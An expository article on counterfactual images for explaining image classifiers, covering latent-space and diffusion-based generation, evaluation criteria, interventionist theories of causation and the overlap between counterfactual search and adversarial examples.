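# Causal and ad hoc counterfactuals in explanations of image classifiers

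## What a counterfactual image is and how it is made

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a picture that an image classifier labels or scores differently from the original. Researchers make such images to explain single decisions. By comparing the two pictures, a person can see one change that would have led to a different answer. That change is sometimes the cause of the original answer, but viewers can also mistake it for the cause when it exploits a quirk of the classifier or comes from the software that drew the new picture.

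An image classifier is a function $f$ that maps the pixels of an image to a score for each label. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of nearly 200,000 numbers, three for each pixel. Training adjusts the weights of $f$ until its scores match the labels people have given to a large set of example images. The classifier being explained is called the target classifier, and its weights stay fixed during the explanation.

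Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, studied a target classifier that scores face photographs for smiling. Its output $f(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a score above some threshold, such as 0.5, counts as "smiling". The training photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with yes-or-no annotations for attributes, which are properties a person can name, such as a smile, a beard or heavy makeup. One question was whether the smiling score would change if the person had longer hair. Hair length should not affect the score, so a systematic change would be evidence of bias.

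### Searching for a nearby input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Their first example is a loan applicant who earned £30,000 a year and was refused, but would have been accepted with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation changes some input variables, holds the others constant, and reports the different score that results. Many explanations of this kind are true of any one decision, and Wachter and colleagues prefer those that change the input least. They call this ideal the "closest possible world", a phrase borrowed from philosophy.

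For a classifier this becomes a search problem. Given an input $x$ and a target score $y'$, find

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(\tilde{x}, x).$$

The first term is a loss that shrinks as the score of the candidate $\tilde{x}$ approaches the target, for instance the squared difference between the two. The second term, $d$, measures how far the candidate lies from the original, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts relative to the loss. Suppose that an unsmiling face scores 0.1 and the target is 0.9. Leaving the photograph unchanged gives a total of 0.64, all from the squared error, while an edit that reaches 0.9 at a distance of 5 gives $5\lambda$. The edit has the lower total with $\lambda = 0.1$ but not with $\lambda = 0.2$. (Wachter and colleagues attach the weight to the loss instead and raise it until the score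 comes close enough to the target.) The search uses the same optimisation methods that train classifiers. They follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the result fastest, but here they adjust the input and keep the weights of $f$ fixed.

The choice of $d$ has a large influence on the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission test score and race. For one student, with a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39, the network predicted a slightly above-average result. They looked for the smallest change that would make the prediction exactly average. When $d$ was plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4. When $d$ was the sum of the absolute changes, each divided by the variable's typical spread in the data, the grade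 average stayed at 3.1 and the test score fell to 34. Both answers are correct about the network, so the choice between them depends only on $d$.

On photographs, the same search tends to return nothing a person could recognise as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues observed that it is essentially the known method for making adversarial examples, images with changes too faint to notice that still flip the classifier's answer. They suspected that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they did not expect counterfactuals to be reliable for pictures until researchers could describe that space better. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, add that blind changes to some 200,000 values will rarely produce anything meaningful, and that penalising the number of changed pixels does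 not help because it would rule out a simple change of lighting, which alters every pixel.

### Generators and latent space

The usual remedy is to search only among images that a generator can draw. A generator $G$ is a separate neural network that has learned from many pictures how to turn a vector of numbers $z$ into a realistic image $G(z)$. The space of these vectors is the latent space. It is often far smaller than the space of pixels: StyleGAN, a well-known family of generators, has a latent space of 512 dimensions. To start from an existing photograph one also needs an encoder $E$, which maps the photograph to a vector from which the generator can approximately redraw it, so that $G(E(x)) \approx x$. The search then runs over $z$, in a form that Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, give for autoencoders:

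$$z' = \arg\min_{z} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(G(z)),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d\big(G(z), x\big), \qquad x' = G(z').$$

This does not guarantee a plausible picture, because the search can still move into regions of latent space that the generator's training barely covered. Goldwasser and Hooker drop the distance term. They start at $E(x)$ and take small gradient steps until the score reaches its target. In one test, a network had misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the steps gradually lengthened the stroke at the top left until the network classified the image as a 6.

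A traversal instead makes a series of images $G(z + \alpha v)$ by increasing $\alpha$ step by step, which moves along one direction $v$ of the latent space. Denton and colleagues used labelled photographs to find directions for attributes such as youth or heavy makeup, then recorded the smiling score as they moved along each one. The investigator chooses the attribute first in a traversal, whereas in a search the gradient of $f$ determines what changes and a person has to interpret the result afterwards. Moving along the chosen direction may also change other attributes, a property of generators known as entanglement.

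A generative adversarial network (GAN), one of three common kinds of generator, trains two networks against each other. The generator network turns random vectors into images and learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real photographs, while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. The basic design has no encoder to turn a photograph into a vector, so researchers either train one separately, as Denton and colleagues did, or search for the vector that best reproduces the photograph. Some methods produce $x'$ directly with a generator that takes the original image and the desired label as inputs.

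An autoencoder has a built-in encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector and can serve as the generator. A variational autoencoder also learns a smooth latent space, so one can encode a face, shift the vector a little and decode a slightly different face. However, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *CLEAR* that the rebuilding can alter regions that should have stayed the same, and their method copies the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited area.

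Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. To make a counterfactual image, one typically adds enough noise to the photograph to blur its details but not its overall layout. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, while the gradient of the target classifier steers the result towards the new label. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), work on counterfactual images has largely moved from GANs and autoencoders to diffusion and the related technique of flow matching. This makes traversals harder, because a standard diffusion model works with noisy images as large as the picture and has no compact latent space. Bender and colleagues use a hybrid that pairs a diffusion decoder with a fixed encoder, which again allows edits along one direction at a time.

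*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) is a current example of the steered kind. To turn an unsmiling face into a smiling one, the method adds noise up to level 60 on a scale of 200 and then removes it step by step. At each step it estimates what the clean image would look like and passes that estimate to the target classifier. It then computes a loss that combines a term for the target label with terms for differences from the original in overall appearance and in individual pixels. This is the 2017 objective with the distance split in two. The method uses the gradient of this loss to adjust the noisy image, but only inside a mask covering the 5 per cent of pixels to which the classifier's loss is most sensitive, plus a small margin. A second, tighter mask limits which changes reach the clean image, and the original photograph fills in the rest. The method recomputes both masks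 at every step, and for smiles the edits are concentrated around the mouth.

So many steps separate the photograph from its altered version that the source of a given change is not obvious. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) criticises generator-based methods in general for this, because the change may reflect the classifier, the generator's learned prior about what images look like, or an accident of the optimisation.

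### The usual quality criteria

Researchers mostly judge counterfactual images by four criteria. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) defines all four for image classifiers, and *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, uses the same four under slightly different names. The table lists measures commonly used for faces, with Guo and colleagues' results for smiling on CelebA.

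| Criterion | Requirement | Common measure for faces | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The target classifier gives $x'$ the target label | Share of images whose label flips | 100% |
| Proximity | $x'$ is close to $x$ | Similarity of the two faces according to a face-recognition network (1 = same) | 0.91 |
| Sparsity | Few features differ between $x$ and $x'$ | Average number of attributes changed | 2.78 |
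| Realism | $x'$ looks like a real image | Fréchet inception distance, a statistical comparison of two sets of images (lower is better) | 0.71 |

Proximity and sparsity are easy to confuse. Slightly brightening a whole photograph is a small change by most measures of distance, but it alters every pixel. The number of changed pixels is therefore a poor measure of sparsity, so *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) instead uses a separate network to recognise 40 attributes in both pictures and counts those that differ. By the same kind of count, the method of Guo and colleagues changed nearly three attributes on average in a task that concerned one, though some of these changes may be recognition errors by the network. A counterfactual can also be valid and close to the original without being useful. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained a generator with a plain penalty on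 pixel distance, it began to add invisible noise that flipped the label, and they had to replace the penalty.

None of the four criteria involves causation. Imagine a counterfactual image in which the corners of the mouth are higher and the cheeks are slightly redder. It flips the label, stays close to the original, changes only two attributes and looks like a photograph. It could meet all four criteria whether the classifier responded to the mouth, the cheeks or both. Chowdhury and colleagues add two further criteria, diversity and faithfulness. Faithfulness is closer to a causal criterion because it requires a counterfactual to be consistent with what the classifier has learned. Guo and colleagues present their images as a source of causal insight, but concede that such results are hard to validate "from a causal perspective" without known correct answers to compare against.

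Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They wanted to help people contest a decision or obtain a better one next time, and they thought it unreasonable to require a lender or a hospital to work out how variables such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies depend on one another. Omitting causal models is defensible for tabular data, where anyone can change the income column, hold the other columns constant and run the classifier again. But in a photograph, a smile is spread over thousands of pixels that also encode the shape of the jaw and the direction of the light, so it is no longer obvious what holding all other variables constant means.

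### Structural causal models

The standard tool for making such phrases precise is the structural causal model, a set of equations that gives the value of each variable as a function of its direct causes and of noise, meaning everything the model leaves out. Take two variables. Let $S$ be 1 if a person is smiling, and let $C$ be 1 if the corners of the eyes are creased:

$$S := U_S, \qquad C := \max(S,\, U_C).$$

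The noise term $U_S$ is 1 for half of all people. Independently, $U_C$, which might stand for bright sunlight, is 1 for one person in five. In this toy model, smiling always creases the eyes, and so does sunlight. Out of 100 people, 50 smile and have creased eyes, and another 10 have creased eyes without smiling. The probability that someone with creased eyes is smiling is therefore 50/60, or about 83 per cent.

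An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves alone everything that does not depend on it. The notation is $do(C = 1)$, and the rule is to delete the equation for $C$, put $C := 1$ in its place and keep the other equation. If a make-up artist draws creases on all 100 faces, 50 people are smiling, exactly as before:

$$P(S = 1 \mid C = 1) = \tfrac{5}{6}, \qquad P(S = 1 \mid do(C = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

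The first quantity describes what we can infer about smiles from creases, and the second describes how creases affect smiles. Creases have no effect on smiles, but smiling causes creases, so everyone's eyes crease under $do(S = 1)$.

A counterfactual in this framework concerns one individual. To calculate it, one recovers that person's noise values, makes the intervention and recomputes the other variables. For an unsmiling person with smooth skin around the eyes, the result is that the skin would have creased if they had smiled. The definition of Wachter and colleagues holds every other variable constant, so it gives a picture of the same person with a raised mouth and the skin around the eyes still smooth. A smiling classifier may well give these two pictures different scores.

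## What makes a counterfactual causal or ad hoc

A target classifier with fixed weights always gives the same pixels the same score. When an edited photograph scores differently from the original, the edited pixels must therefore have caused the difference, even if the edit is too faint to see. In this sense, every counterfactual image is causal at the level of pixels. People disagree about descriptions of the edit, such as "the smile changed, so the score changed", which credit the result to one attribute out of everything that differs between the two pictures.

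### Three causal claims

Such a sentence can express three different claims. The *output claim* is that the attribute affects the classifier's score. The *attribute claim* is that the attribute affects another attribute of the person in the picture. The *label claim* is that the attribute is a cause, an effect or a part of what the true label records. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

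Suppose a classifier that detects smiles was trained on photographs from parties and passport offices. The party guests smile more often than the passport applicants, and more of them wear earrings. When an editor adds earrings to an unsmiling face and changes no other pixels, the smile score rises from 0.45 to 0.60. The output claim is therefore true of the earrings. The attribute and label claims are both false, because earrings do not move the mouth or crease the skin, and they neither cause smiles nor result from them.

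Suppose an editor makes the same person thirty years older, and the hair turns grey as a result. The attribute claim is true because ageing turns hair grey. If the classifier gives both pictures a score of 0.1, the output claim is false. The label claim is also false, because ageing is neither a cause nor an effect of smiling. The older face is a reasonable answer to a what-if question about the person, but it is not a counterfactual image for this classifier because the score did not change.

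The label claim can be true on its own. In the earlier toy model, smiling creases the corners of the eyes. If the classifier responds only to the mouth, editing an image to smooth a smiling person's eyes does not change the score. Nothing else in the face depends on the creases either. The label claim is still true of the creases because they are an effect of smiling.

A changed score can therefore support only an output claim. The other two claims are about faces and require evidence about faces.

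Researchers do merge the claims. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a method that keeps edits away from "spurious factors", which correlate with the label but aren't causally related to it. In their example of a traffic-sign classifier, they consider turning "stop" into "go" by changing the sign's shape far less informative than doing so by changing what is written on it. Their method trains an auxiliary network to predict the label from the spurious part of the image's representation, and penalises edits that alter this network's prediction. They concede that the classifier under study may rely on such factors. But if it does decide by shape, a correct explanation of what changes its output has to cite shape, and the penalty steers the explanation away from it.

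### Lewis and Woodward on causes

Philosophers have long tried to explain causes through counterfactuals. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, gives a simple version in which C causes E if and only if E would occur if C did and would not occur if C did not. The best-known theory of this type comes from David Lewis, who read counterfactuals as statements about possible worlds. Roughly, "if she had smiled, the score would have been high" is true if some world with both the smile and the high score is more similar to ours than any world with the smile and a low score.

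Which world is closest then depends on what makes worlds similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Lewis put avoiding widespread violations of natural law first, then keeping particular facts the same over as large a region as possible, and then avoiding small, local violations. The closest world in which an unsmiling person smiles is thus one where a "small" miracle contracts the muscles of the face and the laws of nature otherwise hold, so the skin around the eyes creases as usual. Wachter and colleagues instead measure the size of the change to the input, which favours a raised mouth with smooth skin around the eyes.

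James Woodward starts from the idea that a cause is a potential means of changing its effect. On his account, X is a total cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X alone would change Y. This definition needs a strict notion of intervention, which he usually illustrates with a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer reading and also brings a storm. Someone who lowers the reading by lowering the air pressure will therefore get a storm, though the barometer did not cause it. If a randomising device sets the reading instead, the reading no longer correlates with storms.

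The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions that rule out such bad experiments. The table applies them to image editing, where X is the attribute, Y is the score and the intervention is the edit.

| Condition on the intervention | Requirement for an edit | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| It is the only cause of X | The edit alone fixes the attribute | The generator partly restores the old mouth |
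| It does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X | The edit reaches the score only through the attribute | The edit also brightens the face |
| No cause of it affects Y by a route that bypasses X | The choice of which pictures to edit is independent of other things that move the score | The editor adds smiles only to well-lit photographs and compares them with the rest |
| It leaves other causes of Y unchanged, except those between X and Y | Lighting, pose and skin stay as they were | Encoding and redrawing the photograph softens the skin before the edit begins |

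The second condition has a counterpart in medicine. An inert drug can still seem to work if being given a pill makes patients expect to recover and that expectation helps them. Giving the drug is then a cause of their recovery, even though taking it is not.

An intervention that also moves other causes of the effect is known as fat-handed. Suppose that a classifier's score is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.2\,M + 0.5\,L,$$

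where $M$ is 1 if the corners of the mouth are raised and $L$ is 1 if the light is bright. An edit meant to add a smile changes both, and the score goes from 0.1 to 0.8. It looks as if the smile was worth 0.7. With the mouth alone the score would have reached only 0.3, which is below a threshold of 0.5, whereas the light alone would have taken it to 0.6 and flipped the label.

Perfectly surgical interventions are sometimes impossible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that moved the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might also pull on the oceans directly. Woodward argues that the causal claim is still legitimate because Newtonian theory lets us calculate what a surgical change would do. No comparable theory predicts the output of a deep network. Unlike the tides, though, a classifier can be run again and again, on as many edited pictures as a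 researcher has time to make.

### A working test

These conditions suggest a working definition. A counterfactual image is causal if its change in output is due to the attribute it is said to alter, and ad hoc if the output changes for some other reason. To support the causal reading, an investigator should establish that:

1. the named attribute changed;
2. nothing else that $f$ responds to changed, except through that attribute;
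3. the result recurs when the same attribute changes by other means and in other images.

Whether a counterfactual is causal or ad hoc depends on the description as well as the picture. In the example with $M$ and $L$, the edited face is an ad hoc counterfactual for "she smiled". It is a reasonably good counterfactual for "the light improved", although the mouth contributed some of the rise.

The words "except through that attribute" cover the case of the creased eyes. If smiling creases the skin, Woodward's distinction between total and direct causes allows the edited picture to either include the creases or leave them out. A direct cause, relative to a set of variables, changes the effect while separate interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed. His example is a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of thrombosis directly and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which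 is also a risk factor. If the two effects cancel exactly, the pill is a direct cause of thrombosis but not a total cause. Similarly, suppose that a classifier adds 0.4 for a raised mouth and subtracts 0.4 for creased eyes, perhaps because many people in its training photographs were squinting into the sun. An unsmiling face scores 0.3. With a raised mouth and smooth eyes it scores 0.7, and with the creases that a real smile would bring it scores 0.3 again. Both results are correct, so anyone explaining the classifier has to make clear which effect they are reporting.

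The third requirement comes from a difference between Woodward and Lewis. For Lewis, a counterfactual's truth depends only on the most similar worlds. An interventionist counterfactual is true only if *every* suitable intervention in the relevant circumstances has the stated result. For example, on the interventionist reading, "if she had smiled with closed lips or with her teeth showing, the classifier would have said 'smiling'" implies that either kind of smile would have been enough. On Lewis's reading, it may imply this only for the kind closer to her actual expression. A search for the smallest sufficient change has the same limitation, since it finds one nearby picture and does not test the others.

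There is also a practical reason to test an attribute by other means. A search that follows the gradient of $f$ selects edits for their effect on the score, so a flip at the end is expected and gives little evidence about the attribute that a viewer happens to notice. A smile that a retoucher paints by hand, without access to the classifier, is a more independent check. The requirement that the effect recur in other images is looser, because a cue may matter only in certain surroundings. The explanation of a single decision can be right even if the same edit doesn't change the score of a face behind a scarf. A fair comparison uses images that are similar in the other respects to which the classifier responds.

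Even an edit that meets all three requirements could be ad hoc. The second requirement covers everything that affects the output, and nobody has a complete list of those factors for a deep network. Investigators therefore check the attributes they can measure, and their confidence should depend on how many plausible alternatives they have excluded.

"Ad hoc" is not a settled term for a type of counterfactual. Qiao and colleagues use "adhoc" for models that are interpretable by design, in contrast to "post-hoc" methods, which explain a model after training. "Unjustified" is closer in meaning. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports that the researchers who introduced that word apply it to counterfactuals that result from artefacts a model has learned and do not represent the true data. The word concerns the relation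 between a counterfactual and the data, so it can apply even when the edit is described accurately.

### When two cues are each enough

Removing a cue doesn't show whether it matters if another cue is sufficient by itself. Suppose that two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If either rock had been missing, the other would still have broken the window, so the simple counterfactual account implies that neither rock broke it. Lewis (2004) admits at the outset of *Causation as Influence* that the simplest counterfactual analysis breaks down because of redundant causes like these.

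The vandals also appear in White, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, who looked for the same pattern in classifiers. Their method, CLEAR Image (not the CLEAR of Zeng and colleagues), starts from a chest X-ray that a classifier has labelled as showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A GAN draws a healthy version of the same chest. The method divides both pictures into matching segments, replaces up to four segments of the original with their healthy counterparts in every combination, and records the classifier's output each time. For one X-ray, two of the segments gave these results:

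| Segment 4 | Segment 11 | Probability of pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.00 |
| Healthy | Original | 1.00 |
| Original | Healthy | 1.00 |
| Healthy | Healthy | 0.43 |

Replacing only segment 4 or only segment 11 would suggest that neither matters. Woodward's notion of a direct cause correctly identifies both as causes, because it allows combinations of interventions. With segment 4 already healthy, replacing segment 11 lowers the probability from 1.00 to 0.43, and the reverse order has the same effect. Similarly, when geneticists suspect that one gene takes over if another fails, they disable the backup first and then vary the gene of interest.

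White and colleagues also work in the opposite direction, from the healthy picture to the diseased one. They fit a logistic regression to the classifier's responses, with a variable for each segment that is 1 if the segment comes from the original X-ray and 0 if it comes from the healthy version. In another example the intercept was −4.9 and the coefficient of segment 9 was 11.7. With every segment healthy, the predicted probability of effusion is

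$$\frac{1}{1+e^{4.9}} \approx 0.01,$$

and inserting segment 9 alone raises it to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(11.7-4.9)}} \approx 0.999.$$

Segment 11 was also enough, without segment 9, to push the probability above 0.99. White and colleagues call this causal overdetermination. They point out that LIME, a popular explanation method that fits a weighted sum, cannot represent it, because two segments that each contributed 0.99 would add up to a probability of 1.98.

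White and colleagues found overdetermination in 17 per cent of their X-rays. Coincidentally, replacing a single segment was enough to flip the label to "healthy" in 17 per cent as well. Another 30 per cent needed two segments, 24 per cent needed three and 24 per cent needed four, and the remaining 5 per cent did not flip with any combination of up to four. Changing one segment at a time would therefore have failed to flip the label in about five X-rays out of six. Not all of these X-rays involve redundancy, since evidence from several regions can add up too. The swaps may also be somewhat fat-handed, because the healthy tissue comes from a GAN and may differ from the original in more than the disease.

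A missing effect is therefore weak evidence in the working test. If a classifier still labels a face "smiling" after an editor lowers the corners of the mouth, the raised mouth was not necessary for that label, given the rest of the picture, but it may still be one of two sufficient cues. The editor can check by flattening the cheeks before changing the mouth, or by adding the raised mouth to a face that has neither cue.

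### Attributes without a sharp boundary

A smile has no exact starting point. For example, the corners of the mouth might rise in equal steps across five pictures, with classifier scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The label flips at the fourth picture. If half of the people asked already see a smile in the third, whether the smile flipped the label depends on where one draws the line between smiling and not smiling, and nothing about the classifier determines that. A graded claim, that each further step raised the score by 0.1 or 0.2, avoids the problem. It requires a scale for the attribute, which is easy to define for the angle of the mouth and much harder for youth or friendliness.

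Attributes that come in several forms are harder to handle. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, deals with such variables. The usual example is total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful component and a protective one, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* adds that the ambiguity would remain in a study with no confounding or random error, because it comes from the choice of variable.

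Smiles can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that a classifier responds mainly to visible teeth. Two editors give the same face a smile that viewers rate at seven out of ten, one with closed lips and one with a row of teeth, and neither changes anything else. The classifier gives the closed-lip smile a score of 0.3 and the smile with teeth 0.9. Each edit meets the first two requirements of the working test, but the result depends on how the smile is made. "The smile flipped the label" is therefore too coarse to be called true or false, and "the teeth flipped the label" is a better description. An attribute can be split like this repeatedly, and an investigator may reasonably stop once different ways of making the change give similar scores.

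### Whether the output claim needs a causal model

Chou and colleagues selected 240 documents on causality and counterfactuals in explainable AI from three databases. They compared 25 counterfactual algorithms that can explain any type of model and found that only one, Recourse, was based on a formal theory of causation. Recourse is for tabular data. It recommends actions to a person who wants a different decision, and it treats each action as an intervention in a structural causal model that may be incomplete. The other 24 include all eight algorithms that can handle images. Chou and colleagues conclude that most of the 25 algorithms deliver "spurious correlations rather than cause/effects relationships".

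This verdict is too strong for output claims. A correlation is spurious when two things vary together and neither affects the other. Somebody who changes an input and runs the classifier again is experimenting on $f$, the entire mechanism between the input and the score, rather than observing a correlation. The experiment does not require a model of how incomes, illnesses or faces come about.

White and colleagues defend CLEAR Image along these lines against the criticism that counterfactuals can recommend a poor or impossible course of action if they ignore dependencies between features. When a person acts to change one feature, others that depend on it may change too. They reply that their method is meant to explain the classifier's local input–output behaviour and gives no advice on what to do. Highlighting a zebra's stripes may explain why a classifier did not answer "horse", though nobody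 can act on it. They also think a list of counterfactuals is incomplete without an equation that shows how the cues combine, but this equation models the classifier, so they can check it directly. For the X-ray in the table, the equation predicted a probability of 0.44 after both replacements, and the classifier gave 0.43.

The defence is weaker for a smile, which an investigator cannot set like a single column or segment. To measure its direct effect, the investigator must choose which other attributes to hold fixed and find a way to do it, but still doesn't need to know how those attributes influence each other. Measuring the total effect does require causal knowledge, because an editor must know that smiling creases the eyes to decide whether the creases belong in the picture. For that purpose, Chou and colleagues are right that something is missing.

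## Changes that exploit quirks of the classifier

Adversarial examples, which are images changed so faintly that the difference is hard to see but the classifier's label flips, are the clearest candidates for ad hoc counterfactuals. They are possible partly because an image has so many pixels, and tiny changes to each can add up. For example, a classifier might compute the log-odds of a class as a weighted sum, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, over 200,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. It would give an image with a score of −8 a probability of about 0.03 per cent of belonging to the class. Raising each value that has a positive weight by 0.004 and lowering the others by the same amount increases the score by $200{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.004 = 8$, which brings the probability to 50 per cent. This moves each value by only about one of the 256 brightness levels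 in an ordinary image file.

Researchers disagree about whether real networks are vulnerable for this reason. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reviews several competing explanations. Some researchers blame this kind of near-linearity, while others think that adversarial examples lie in regions the training data barely cover.

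### One optimisation problem, two names

The change in this example is also what a counterfactual search would return. For a linear score, the smallest change (in squared distance) that reaches a target score $s$ is

$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Here $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 20$, so each value moves by $(8/20) \times 0.01 = 0.004$, as before. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the search of Wachter and colleagues with two standard attacks and showed that, with suitable settings, all three give the same answer for a locally linear classifier. They also tested the methods on tabular data about incomes and bail decisions, measuring for each person how closely a counterfactual method and an attack agreed when the changes to the input variables were ranked. The average rank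 correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both methods searched the inputs directly or both used a generator, and as low as 0.63 when only one used a generator.

Wachter and colleagues had already called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they argued that attacks use distance measures that spread the change over many variables, and that the resulting images do not belong to any possible world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image, and that change is as concentrated as possible but explains nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since some still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. Browne and Swift conclude that generating counterfactuals and generating adversarial examples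 are formally the same, and differ only in what the changed variables mean to people. Unlike the redness of one pixel, for example, "income" means something to a loan applicant.

Freiesleben thinks counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different objects. If a classifier is always right, the nearest image to a 3 that it labels 9 will be a real 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example has to receive a wrong label. Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, which is that an attacker can use any altered input that is close enough, but a counterfactual should be the closest one. Otherwise it may include changes that don't affect the output. For example, if an alternative loan application has a higher income and also a different gender, gender will look like a cause even if the model ignores it.

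Freiesleben also describes an applicant who gets a loan by declaring two more pets than she has. This is an attack, yet anyone can understand what changed. The output claim is true of the number of pets, but the label claim is presumably false. Freiesleben's criterion therefore concerns the label claim, and he suggests that adversarial examples might be defined as small changes to causally irrelevant features. Browne and Swift ask instead whether an output claim can be put into words.

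Neither criterion is the same as being ad hoc. In the earlier example of an edit that added a smile and also brightened the light, the new label is correct, so Freiesleben would not count the picture as adversarial. It is still an ad hoc counterfactual for "she smiled", because the brighter light caused most of the change in the classifier's output.

### Whether an invisible change explains anything

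The main argument for calling an adversarial flip ad hoc is that it fails the first requirement of the working test, that the named attribute changed. Noise can raise an unsmiling face's score for smiling from 0.1 to 0.9 without changing the mouth or any other attribute a person could name. A weaker argument is that the effect is fragile. Freiesleben notes that a poor print, a new camera angle or a different background may undo it, but attackers can optimise for stability, as one group did with a 3-D printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle.

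One could object that the noise did change the score, so a picture that contains it accurately shows what $f$ responds to. Freiesleben cites work by Ilyas and colleagues that supports this objection. They found that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training data that predict the label well but that small changes can easily disrupt. On this view, the classifier has learned real patterns that people do not use, and an engineer would want to know about them.

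The two sides have different claims in view. The defender makes an output claim about a pattern of pixels, and it is true. The critic denies an output claim about a nameable attribute, such as the smile, and often a label claim as well. Neither side is making an attribute claim. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the pattern does carry information about the label, but predicting a label is not the same as being causally connected with it. (Shortcuts such as watermarks raise the same problem, but they are stable and visible.)

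### Searching in latent space

Searching in a generator's latent space excludes most pixel noise, because a few hundred latent numbers cannot set 200,000 pixel values independently, but it does not exclude every adversarial change. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that one latent counterfactual method and one published attack have the same objective if they use the same generator. Both search for the smallest latent step that changes the label.

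Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, show how a latent search can fail even on handwritten digits. They used REVISE, which minimises the latent-space objective given earlier, with a variational autoencoder as the generator. One search to turn a 5 into a 1 ended at a meaningless symbol that the classifier classified as a 1 with a probability of at least 0.99, even though they had trained it to resist attacks. Searching against 50 classifiers at once hardly helped.

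Their explanation is that an autoencoder gives most of its latent space to realistic digits and leaves only a thin layer for the unrealistic shapes between two classes. A classifier trained on pixels can place its boundary anywhere in that layer, and its predicted probability jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 within a short distance. The search stops as soon as it reaches its target, so it may stop inside the layer. Theobald and colleagues got better images by training a new classifier on the latent vectors, but those images explain the new classifier, not the original.

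Goldwasser and Hooker embrace the resemblance to attacks and call their search, which has no distance term, Counterfactual Attacks. Each step is

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. For faces that scored below 0.5 the target was 0.75. For the others it was 0.25, and the steps went in the opposite direction. On CelebA they used a StyleGAN3 generator and four classifiers, with accuracies of 91 per cent for smiling, 90 for gender, 87 for youth and 80 for attractiveness.

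They also measured how much each of a list of labelled attributes had changed. They trained a simple model to predict each attribute from the latent vector, and scored the attribute by the difference between the model's predictions for the two pictures. Over 100 faces, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the attributes with the highest average scores for youth, attractiveness and femininity. Such scores could help to expose an adversarial change, because the classifier's label would change while the attribute scores stayed close to zero. But the scores can miss changes to attributes that aren't on the list. In one gender counterfactual the hair became much shorter, which the scores did not show because CelebA has no label for hair length.

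Goldwasser and Hooker aimed for ease of use and did not run a broad benchmark. They compared their images only with edits along fixed attribute directions, and those edits explained different classifiers. The procedure does not check for adversarial changes, so the realism of its images depends on the generator and on stopping early.

### Paths that take account of the image

A latent step of a given length may barely alter the image in one region of the latent space and transform it in another. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this. Let $J(z)$ be the matrix of rates at which each output value changes with each latent coordinate. A small step $\delta$ then changes the output by about $J\delta$, and the squared size of that change is $\delta^\top J^\top J\, \delta$. The matrix $M = J^\top J$ is a Riemannian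 metric, a rule for measuring length that varies from place to place. The method adds a term to $M$ that makes steps count as longer where the generator is uncertain, which keeps the search near the training data. It then multiplies the gradient by $M^{-1}$, which steers the search toward directions that improve the score over a short distance, as measured by $M$.

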